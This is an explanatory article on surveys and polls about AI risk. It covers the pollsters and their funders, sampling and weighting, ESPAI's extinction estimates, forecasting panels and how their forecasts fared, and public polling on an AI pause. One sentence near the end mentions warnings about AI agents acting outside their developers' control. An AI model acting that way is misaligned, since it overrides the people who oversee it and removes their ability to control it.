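# Surveys and polls on AI risk: who runs them, how they work and how they are used

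## Who runs the surveys, and what to check first in any of them

Surveys and polls on AI risk record what people think about the harm that artificial intelligence might do, from lost jobs and misinformation to human extinction. Some go to experts, mostly researchers who publish on AI, and collect forecasts as well as opinions. Others go to the general public. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the AI SHARE database, which holds data from more than 200 studies between 2014 and 2023. Only a few of the results reach newspapers and legislators, and most of those come from a small set of people and organisations.

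### Academic and research institutes

Baobao Zhang is a political scientist who studies what the public and elites think of AI. In 2019 she and Allan Dafoe published *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. She is now an associate professor at Syracuse University. The Maxwell School's page *Baobao Zhang* lists grants from the US National Science Foundation, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and the philanthropies of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Her aims are academic. She wants to explain opinion and trust, and she publishes in journals.

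Dafoe founded GovAI and was its first director. He is now Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind and sits on GovAI's board, according to the Oxford Martin School's page *Allan Dafoe*. So someone who helped begin this line of polling now works for a company that the polls are partly about, though he took the job after the 2019 report came out.

Noemi Dreksler, an experimental psychologist, led GovAI's surveys of the public, AI researchers and local US officials. She has since moved to its risk management team, where she studies the practices of AI companies, according to GovAI's page *Noemi Dreksler*. GovAI is now an independent non-profit that does research to help decision-makers handle the arrival of advanced AI. Its 2025 funders included Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.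 Its 2026 research plans do not include a line of work on public opinion, so its figures on what the public thinks are likely to be a few years old.

The Forecasting Research Institute works mostly with predictions. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments produced the term "superforecaster" for someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions in such contests. The institute aims to improve decisions on high-stakes issues through better forecasts (*About FRI*). It runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answered an eighth wave of questions in April and May 2026. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.08 million for the institute over three years (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). It separately recommended $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts.

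### Organisations close to effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Many of its members count preventing a catastrophe from AI among their top priorities, and several of the best-known surveys come from organisations that are part of the movement or close to it.

Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which she ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In TIME's profile *Katja Grace*, she says she does not enjoy running it, but that anyone who listened only to the loudest few researchers on Twitter would get a quite different picture of the field. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records a $345,000 grant for the survey in August 2023, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

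Jamie Elsey and David Moss have polled the US public for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that paid for their 2023 poll itself. They write in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) that their estimates may inform both policy and advocacy on reducing AI risk. The Sentience Institute, an American non-profit, tracks whether people extend moral concern to AI systems and also asks about risk. Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory, in the Netherlands, aims to make more people aware of threats to humanity's survival, and has used surveys to test whether articles and videos change people's minds. The Sentience Institute and the Observatory both depend on donors.

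### An advocacy pollster and two general ones

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute in 2023. On its home page, the institute describes its work as independent research and polling for policymakers, the media and the public. It also argues there for oversight of computing infrastructure and for safety evaluations before companies deploy their systems. It seems to be an advocacy pollster, one that gathers opinion data to support policies it already favours. Its figures may still be accurate, but the home page doesn't list its funders or include the questions behind the headline percentages.

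YouGov is a commercial polling company. It runs its own polls, which bring it publicity, and sells fieldwork to clients, who have included Colson's institute. The Pew Research Center gets most of its money from The Pew Charitable Trusts, takes no position on policy, and publishes its surveys as public information.

### Whom the pollster asked, and how

A reader who sees a survey figure on AI risk needs to know whom the pollster asked, how it recruited them, how many answered, what the exact question was, and who paid for the survey.

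The term "AI experts" has no fixed meaning. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published in leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Sometimes one release combines very different groups. In February 2024, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center released a national Ipsos poll together with its own worldwide canvass of experts (*Research Methodologies*, 2024). The poll was meant to describe a whole country, while the canvass percentages describe only the people who replied.

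The reliability of a public poll depends mostly on how the pollster recruits respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses. Pew recruits its main US panel this way. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, so the pollster can estimate how large the error from chance is likely to be.

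An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, and the pollster picks respondents from that pool. YouGov generally uses this method. Elsey and Moss also used it in April 2023, when they recruited 2,523 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for small payments (£0.75 for about five minutes here). Prolific's users saw only the description "A survey about current attitudes", which kept people with a special interest in AI from seeking the survey out. But Prolific's users may still differ from other Americans in ways that the neutral description could not fix.

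### Weighting and the margin of error

Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by weighting, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Elsey and Moss used a related but more elaborate method, multilevel regression and poststratification. They estimated from their sample how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then predicted the answers for each combination of those traits and averaged the predictions, weighting each by that combination's share of the US adult population.

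Weighting reduces a poll's precision, and a reader can often work out by how much. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, half of whom give some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points. Suppose a pollster states a margin of 4.2 points for a weighted poll of 1,000 people. Solving the same formula for the sample size gives (0.98 ÷ 0.042)², or about 545, so the weighted poll is only about as precise as a simple random sample of 545 people.

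An imbalance in education alone can cut a poll's effective sample nearly in half. If 780 of 1,000 respondents are graduates, in a population where graduates make up 40%, weighting counts each graduate's answer about 0.51 times and each non-graduate's about 2.73 times. A standard approximation for the effective sample is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 543. If a poll of 1,000 has weights like these and a stated margin of 3.1 points, the pollster has left the weighting out of the calculation. Margins are larger for subgroups, at about 6.2 points for 250 respondents before any weighting.

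For an opt-in panel, even the 545 rests on the assumption that people who join panels think like people of the same age, education and so on who don't, which no formula can check. Elsey and Moss give a separate range for each estimate, say that no single margin applies to all of them, and concede that nobody can correct for every sampling bias. They did test one likely problem, that an online sample underrepresents people who are seldom online. Weighting by internet use changed their results little, and where infrequent users differed, they tended to be more concerned about AI. The survey still could not reach people who never go online, about 7% of US adults in Pew's 2021 data.

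### How many answered

The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answered it. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 researchers and about 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace compares this with an analysis by Hamilton (2003) of 199 surveys. Their median response rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect a rate nearer 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%. So 15% is respectable for a survey of this kind, though a rate that low could still bias the results.

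Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from people who don't. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 people, 150 answer, and 75 of those hold some view. The reported figure is 50%. If none of the 850 people who didn't answer hold the view, the true share is 75 in 1,000, or 7.5%. If all of them hold it, the share is 925 in 1,000, or 92.5%. Inviting 20,000 people wouldn't narrow that range if the response rate stayed at 15%. The uncertainty is even greater for a median, which could be any number if more than half of the group doesn't answer.

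The case against bias has to come from the survey's design, because the extremes can't be ruled out by arithmetic, even though nobody believes them. Grace's team wrote to each researcher individually, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paid $50, and sent many reminders. They also compared respondents with non-respondents where they could. For example, women took part at about 66% of the base rate. Since women make up roughly a tenth of the researchers, raising their participation to the base rate could change a result by at most three or four percentage points, even if every woman disagreed with every man.

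Respondents who reported giving little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for an extinction-level outcome, the same as respondents overall. This is the survey's best evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the headline number. It is weaker evidence against the opposite problem, that sceptics may have ignored the invitation because they dislike this kind of research. Grace offered non-respondents a link to explain themselves in 2024, but only 12 out of tens of thousands replied, too few to settle the question. Two of the 12 gave reasons of that sort.

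Dropping out partway is a smaller worry, because the same worst-case reasoning gives a narrow range. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were all the least concerned people in the sample, the true median would be the current 47.5th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the current median.

### The question and the average

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is put rather than by its subject. Such effects are harder to prove than to suspect. In spring 2023 YouGov tried three wordings of a question on pausing some AI research and found 58% to 61% support. Elsey and Moss found 51% with their own wording, which gave the views of technology leaders on both sides and left out how many had signed the open letter calling for the pause. They suggest that their more neutral wording may explain the gap. That is possible,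 but one of YouGov's wordings also included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support. The two polls also used different panels. A proper test gives different wordings to randomly chosen parts of a single sample, as Grace's team does with several of its questions.

Wording can also make answers ambiguous. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. Elsey and Moss point out that a respondent could take this as a question about how likely the event is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel.

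When the answers are numbers, it matters which average the researchers report. Suppose five people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 19.6%, mostly because of the one answer of 80%. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents said 5% or more and at least half said 5% or less, but it doesn't show how many said 80%.

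### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, under its old name or its new one, has funded AI Impacts, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute, and it lists potential risks from advanced AI among its focus areas. The three organisations run separate surveys but share a funder. Grace argues in the AI Impacts document that there is little reason to please any one funder, because money for such surveys has been easy to find. She adds that much of it goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias only to feel obliged to bring the bias back. This seems a good answer to the charge that results are shaded to suit funders, but it does not address the influence funders still have over which surveys exist at all.

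The first difficulty with a public poll can be finding out who sponsored it. A "YouGov poll" may be YouGov's own, or a client may have paid for it and helped shape the questions. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, lists the facts that every poll should disclose, including the sponsor, the recruitment method, the dates and the weighting. Elsey and Moss go through the list item by item in an appendix. They name Rethink Priorities itself as the sponsor and point to its financial disclosures, where a reader would have to look for the donors.

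## Surveying AI researchers and forecasters

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire on the future of AI to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in every area), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 answered. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by some time between 2040 and 2050. Respondents put the chance that this would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. It is hard to say whose opinion these figures represent, because they combine the answers of all four groups, and people who attend AGI conferences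 already consider the subject worth their time.

### How ESPAI works

Katja Grace's survey, ESPAI, has a more clearly defined population: everyone who published at certain leading venues in the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 these were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023 Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 failed. Of the remaining people, 2,778 (15%) answered. In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

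Each respondent answered only part of the questionnaire. They estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks chosen at random from 39, so each task received about 250 estimates. These numbers are small because of the random assignment, not because people skipped the questions they disliked, as some critics have inferred. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a year. Grace's team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three pairs, which yields a probability for every year, and then averages the curves of all respondents. The group's "50% year" is the year in which that average reaches 50%. If three respondents put the probability at 90%, 40% and 20% for a given year, that year would be the group's 50% year, although two of the three thought the milestone would probably come later.

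The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% year had been 2061 in the 2016 round and 2060 in the 2022 round, so it moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year after the 2022 round.

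Other respondents were asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2116. The two dates have been more than sixty years apart in all three rounds, though they ought to be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace's team doesn't know why. The gap may be a framing effect, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only people answering the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the labour question came after a series of questions about particular jobs.

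The forecasts also depended on the answer format. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), while the other half were given fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, or about 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, or about 2057. The reported date of 2047 therefore depends on using both formats equally. The shift to earlier dates since 2022 is more solid, because even the fixed-years format gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined forecast had the year before.

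### What respondents said about extinction

All respondents answered a question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They divided 100% probability among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

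| Event | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The median is higher in the third row than in the second, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could bring about such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. But naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely, and I would not read much into the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10%.

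Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The mean probability of such an outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while respondents came to expect HLMI much sooner. Respondents did not generally favor slowing down. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 39% faster and 27% the current speed.

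In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 round were coming soon. That post was still the newest on the AI Impacts blog in January 2026, and the results do not appear to have come out since. The latest published ESPAI answers are therefore three years old.

### The critics and Grace's replies

Several researchers on the 2023 invitation list explained their objections in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them made people assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The question on long-run effects does contain this assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, and their medians were as high or higher.

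He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and notes that nobody asks them to back up their numbers. This complaint is harder to answer, and Grace largely concedes it in the FAQ she wrote for AI Impacts in October 2025, where she treats the answers as rough guesses. She argues that they still matter because people used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses from thousands of researchers are enough to refute that. This seems right to me, but refuting that claim is a much weaker use of the survey than quoting 5% as an estimate of the danger.

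Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey by Grace's team and later regretted it. He said that the extinction questions name no mechanism and that such vague notions draw attention away from harms happening now. Headlines in January 2024 focused on the 5% figure, but the survey also asked about more everyday harms, and half of the respondents reached those questions before any mention of extinction. The most common worry was the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern.

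Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that ESPAI's sample leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Its results therefore don't represent the people who publish there. She also suspected that busy senior researchers ignore such invitations, and authors with over 1,000 citations did take part at only 69% of the base rate. But this made little difference to the answers, since 59% of the highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents.

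The survey has also drawn suspicion for its ties to effective altruism, through its funders and Grace's own circle. Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond. As a rough upper limit on their share, she notes that only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The 5% median does not depend on them, since the median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject. The share answering at least 10% depends slightly more on them. If all of that 10.3% had given such an answer to the first extinction question, removing them would lower the share from 47% to about 41%.

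People might also have quit when they saw what the survey was about. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 answered nothing. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so this too is unlikely to have caused a large bias. Grace most readily admits a weakness in the wording. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers very different futures, and some respondents wrote that they had something other than extinction in mind, so shortening the result to "a 5% risk of extinction" claims more than the respondents did.

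### Other surveys of researchers

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the first ESPAI, led a separate survey in 2019 with Noemi Dreksler, Allan Dafoe and others. They wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (about 20%) answered. The median probability respondents gave to HLMI having "extremely bad" long-run effects was 2%. Grace's team got 5% from authors at the same two conferences in both 2016 and 2022. I know of no reason to think researchers became less worried in 2019 and then more worried again, so the gap probably indicates roughly how much these small medians can vary between surveys.

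Zhang's team asked more about ethics and governance than Grace has. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they report that researchers placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, particularly logistics. A strong majority wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

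In 2022 Julian Michael, Samuel Bowman and colleagues surveyed people who publish on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They called it a metasurvey because respondents also guessed how the rest of the field would answer. Of the 6,323 researchers in the target population, 327 (about 5%) took part. About 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably agree or disagree that this is "plausible", so the 36% is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

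The 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than ESPAI, despite its 4% response rate. Grace, who has a stake in the comparison, points out that O'Donovan's team did not report any effort to measure non-response bias and excluded about 20% of the completed questionnaires.

Some polls include only AI safety specialists, such as one of 59 leaders in the field in February 2026. Severin Field has also interviewed 25 researchers, and interviews can capture reasoning that percentages don't. Few people who think AI is harmless make a career of AI safety, so results from such a group reflect opinion within it, not among AI researchers in general.

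### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a persuasion tournament in 2022 to get more considered answers. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams, and could earn money by changing other people's minds, but few people changed their views. Grace and colleagues report that by the end, the 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%.

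| Group | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI | Median 5% |
| Zhang's survey, 2019 | Extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI | Median 2% |
| NLP metasurvey, 2022 | Nuclear-war-level catastrophe this century is plausible | 36% agree |
| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

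The superforecasters' record is a limited reason to side with them, because it comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has a record on questions about 2100. The tournament had few AI experts, and the 95% interval around their 3% estimate runs from 0.49% to 10%.

The institute also ran an experiment with college graduates that casts doubt on these numbers. Some participants saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of participants who answered the ordinary way. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 15 million. The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

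Grace doesn't think this means that ESPAI's 5% is really a tiny number badly expressed. She argues that a researcher whose true guess was 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She adds that she knows of only one such result, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest. I find her first argument persuasive for the median. Still, ESPAI's respondents never got the odds version, and it would be easy to give it to a random half of them.

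The institute launched its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and sends it new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts 339 experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 119 of them work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

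The first LEAP report misstated one of its results. It said that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The question had actually asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute sensibly wanted a question it could score later, but the answers don't measure how likely experts think rapid progress is. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would answer 25%. After commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The correction doesn't show how many panellists misread the question, though at least one has said that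 he did.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on its LEAP panel forecast AGI by 2050, on the condition that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and even odds some years later.

### How the forecasts have fared

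Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, but some forecasts about AI capabilities can already be checked. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

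The most striking case came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September.

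ESPAI's 2023 respondents estimated when an AI given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". They expected this about 20 years after AI could write a bestselling novel, which they thought likely within a decade. They therefore gave it a 50% chance of happening by around mid-century.

The Riemann proof does not meet the description, because Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The September Navier–Stokes result comes much closer to meeting it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal system. According to the account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the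 company had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, and they solved this one in about 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on a rival proof with Alpöge, says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. If that information shaped the prompts, the result may not meet the condition about human input. Even so, ESPAI respondents were estimating when the task would become feasible for a leading lab, and their date now looks more than twenty years too late.

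LEAP's question was easier in that it counted substantial help from AI, but stricter about when a problem was solved. Experts gave median probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The Riemann proof seems to fit that wording well, but a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years' wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, had read those rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

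No proof from 2026 can satisfy the two-year rule by the end of 2027. Mayland will therefore probably score better on that date than the experts who said 10%, even though AI solved two of the problems before 2027 began. The outcome for 2030 is still open, because Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper, and the Clay institute took seven years after publication to recognise the only Millennium problem solved before 2026.

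A more recent forecast was less open to interpretation. Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, the institute asked superforecasters whether another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and they gave it a 10% chance. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this miss alone would be weak evidence. Together with the task-length forecast and ESPAI's mid-century date, it suggests that both experts and superforecasters have been underestimating how fast AI is progressing.

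## Polling the public about AI risk

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, published in January 2019, is useful today mostly as a baseline from before ChatGPT. They collected 2,387 online responses and matched them down to a sample of 2,000, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). AI Impacts kept adding to that list, which had 45 polls by January 2024.

Respondents read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use before they gave their views. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% didn't know. Support was 57% among people with four-year college degrees and 29% among those with a high school education or less. Fewer respondents, 31%, supported developing high-level machine intelligence, and 27% opposed it. Zhang and Dafoe defined this as machines that beat the median person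 at almost all economically relevant tasks, which is a looser definition than ESPAI's.

A much larger majority, 82%, agreed that AI and robots require careful management, and 6% disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether the statement mentioned AI, robots or both, and the answers hardly changed. But the result doesn't tell a legislator much, because hardly anyone would argue against careful management and people tend to agree with statements put to them in surveys.

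Each respondent also rated five out of 15 possible global risks. On average, they gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance of seriously affecting at least a tenth of the world's population within ten years, and rated the impact at 2.29, where 2 is moderate and 3 is severe. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives 69% and 2.87 for natural disasters, and 49% and 3.04 for weapons of mass destruction. AI was near the bottom on both measures. The 45% is not believable as a forecast, because the averages for all 15 risks imply about eight such disasters within a decade. The middle answer option was 40–60%, and respondents may have chosen it because they were unsure. The ranking is more informative than the level, though it too covers only ten years. When asked about the eventual effects of high-level machine intelligence, 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction".

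### Dreksler's survey and review

Dreksler and her GovAI colleagues put the careful-management statement to about 4,000 people in the United States and Europe and released preliminary results in February 2023. In these results, 91% agreed, compared with 83% in 2018 for the version that mentioned only AI. AI Impacts cautions that the results were partial and may not be representative. Because agreement is already close to 100%, future polls using this question can't show much further increase.

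Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed the wider literature using the AI SHARE database, which holds about 1,800 questions. They found mixed feelings about AI that may lean towards concern in both the US and the UK. Most people in North America and Europe expected AI to raise unemployment but not to take their own job in the next few years. People supported regulation but had low to middling trust in technology companies, and often not much more in governments. Respondents in China and India were often more positive than those in the West. They also noted a shortage of high-quality tracking studies, which makes it hard to distinguish changes in opinion from changes in the questions asked.

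### What wording did to a pause question

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest AI systems. Within three weeks, pollsters had asked the public about the idea in at least five ways. YouGov (2023) ran the first poll, a one-day survey of 20,810 adults. It then randomly split a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens into thirds and asked each third a different version of the question. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults its own version on 14 April.

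YouGov always asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", while Rethink Priorities asked about a pause on certain kinds of AI research. The table shows what respondents read before answering. The last column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure.

| Poll | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
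| YouGov, 3 April | More than 1,000 technology leaders signed a letter calling for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity" | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same text | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same text, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits | 60% | 20% | 75% |
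| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | Some technology leaders signed a letter calling for a pause, and other technology leaders disagree | 51% | 25% | 67% |

YouGov reasonably concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the wordings it tried. But about 333 people answered each version, so the margin of error on each figure is more than five points, and the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

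Even with identical wording, support fell from 69% to 61% between two YouGov polls about a week apart, which is more than chance would usually produce. The second poll covered citizens only, and its pause question came after a series of questions about the end of humanity. Interest in the letter may also have faded. Whatever the cause, the gap is almost as large as the one between YouGov's second poll and Rethink's.

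Rethink's figure is probably lower partly because it offered a neutral option, which 20% chose, while YouGov's respondents had to pick a side or say they were unsure. The last column removes most of that difference, but Rethink is still five to nine points below YouGov's second poll, so Rethink's wording or its Prolific sample may have mattered too.

Anyone who quotes two-thirds support for a pause is therefore quoting the highest of five results. It is much safer to say that supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one, because that holds in every row. It also held in June 2023, when YouGov found 56% in support and 20% opposed.

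### Asking about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and executives signed it. A few days later Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. A YouGov poll on the statement at about the same time found that 55% agreed and 18% disagreed.

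Rethink also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%. Public First, a British polling company, had asked a similar question in March with six answer options and found a median of 1%. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's true estimates must be far below 15%, because they consider several other threats bigger. That doesn't quite follow, since people may overestimate every threat at once, as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents apparently did. A better conclusion is that most people have no settled number in mind and that their answers depend largely on the answer format.

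Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. Elsey and Moss estimated in April 2023 that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. A YouGov poll that gave no time frame found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely.

Public concern about AI looks smaller when polls compare it with other threats. When Elsey and Moss had people pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and only 4% AI. This format records only first choices, so many people could rank AI high without the result showing it. YouGov let respondents rate nine threats separately, and AI came fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 66% for nuclear weapons and 52% for climate change.

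The same list provides a rough check on how much such answers mean. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI. The latter result is illogical, and it resembles the pattern among the researchers ESPAI surveyed, who gave a higher median estimate when the question named a cause.

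### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, amid warnings about AI agents acting outside their developers' control. Politico and Public First found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. News outlets reworded this result, some more loosely than others. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is fairly close to the answer people gave. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents a judgement about risk as fear.

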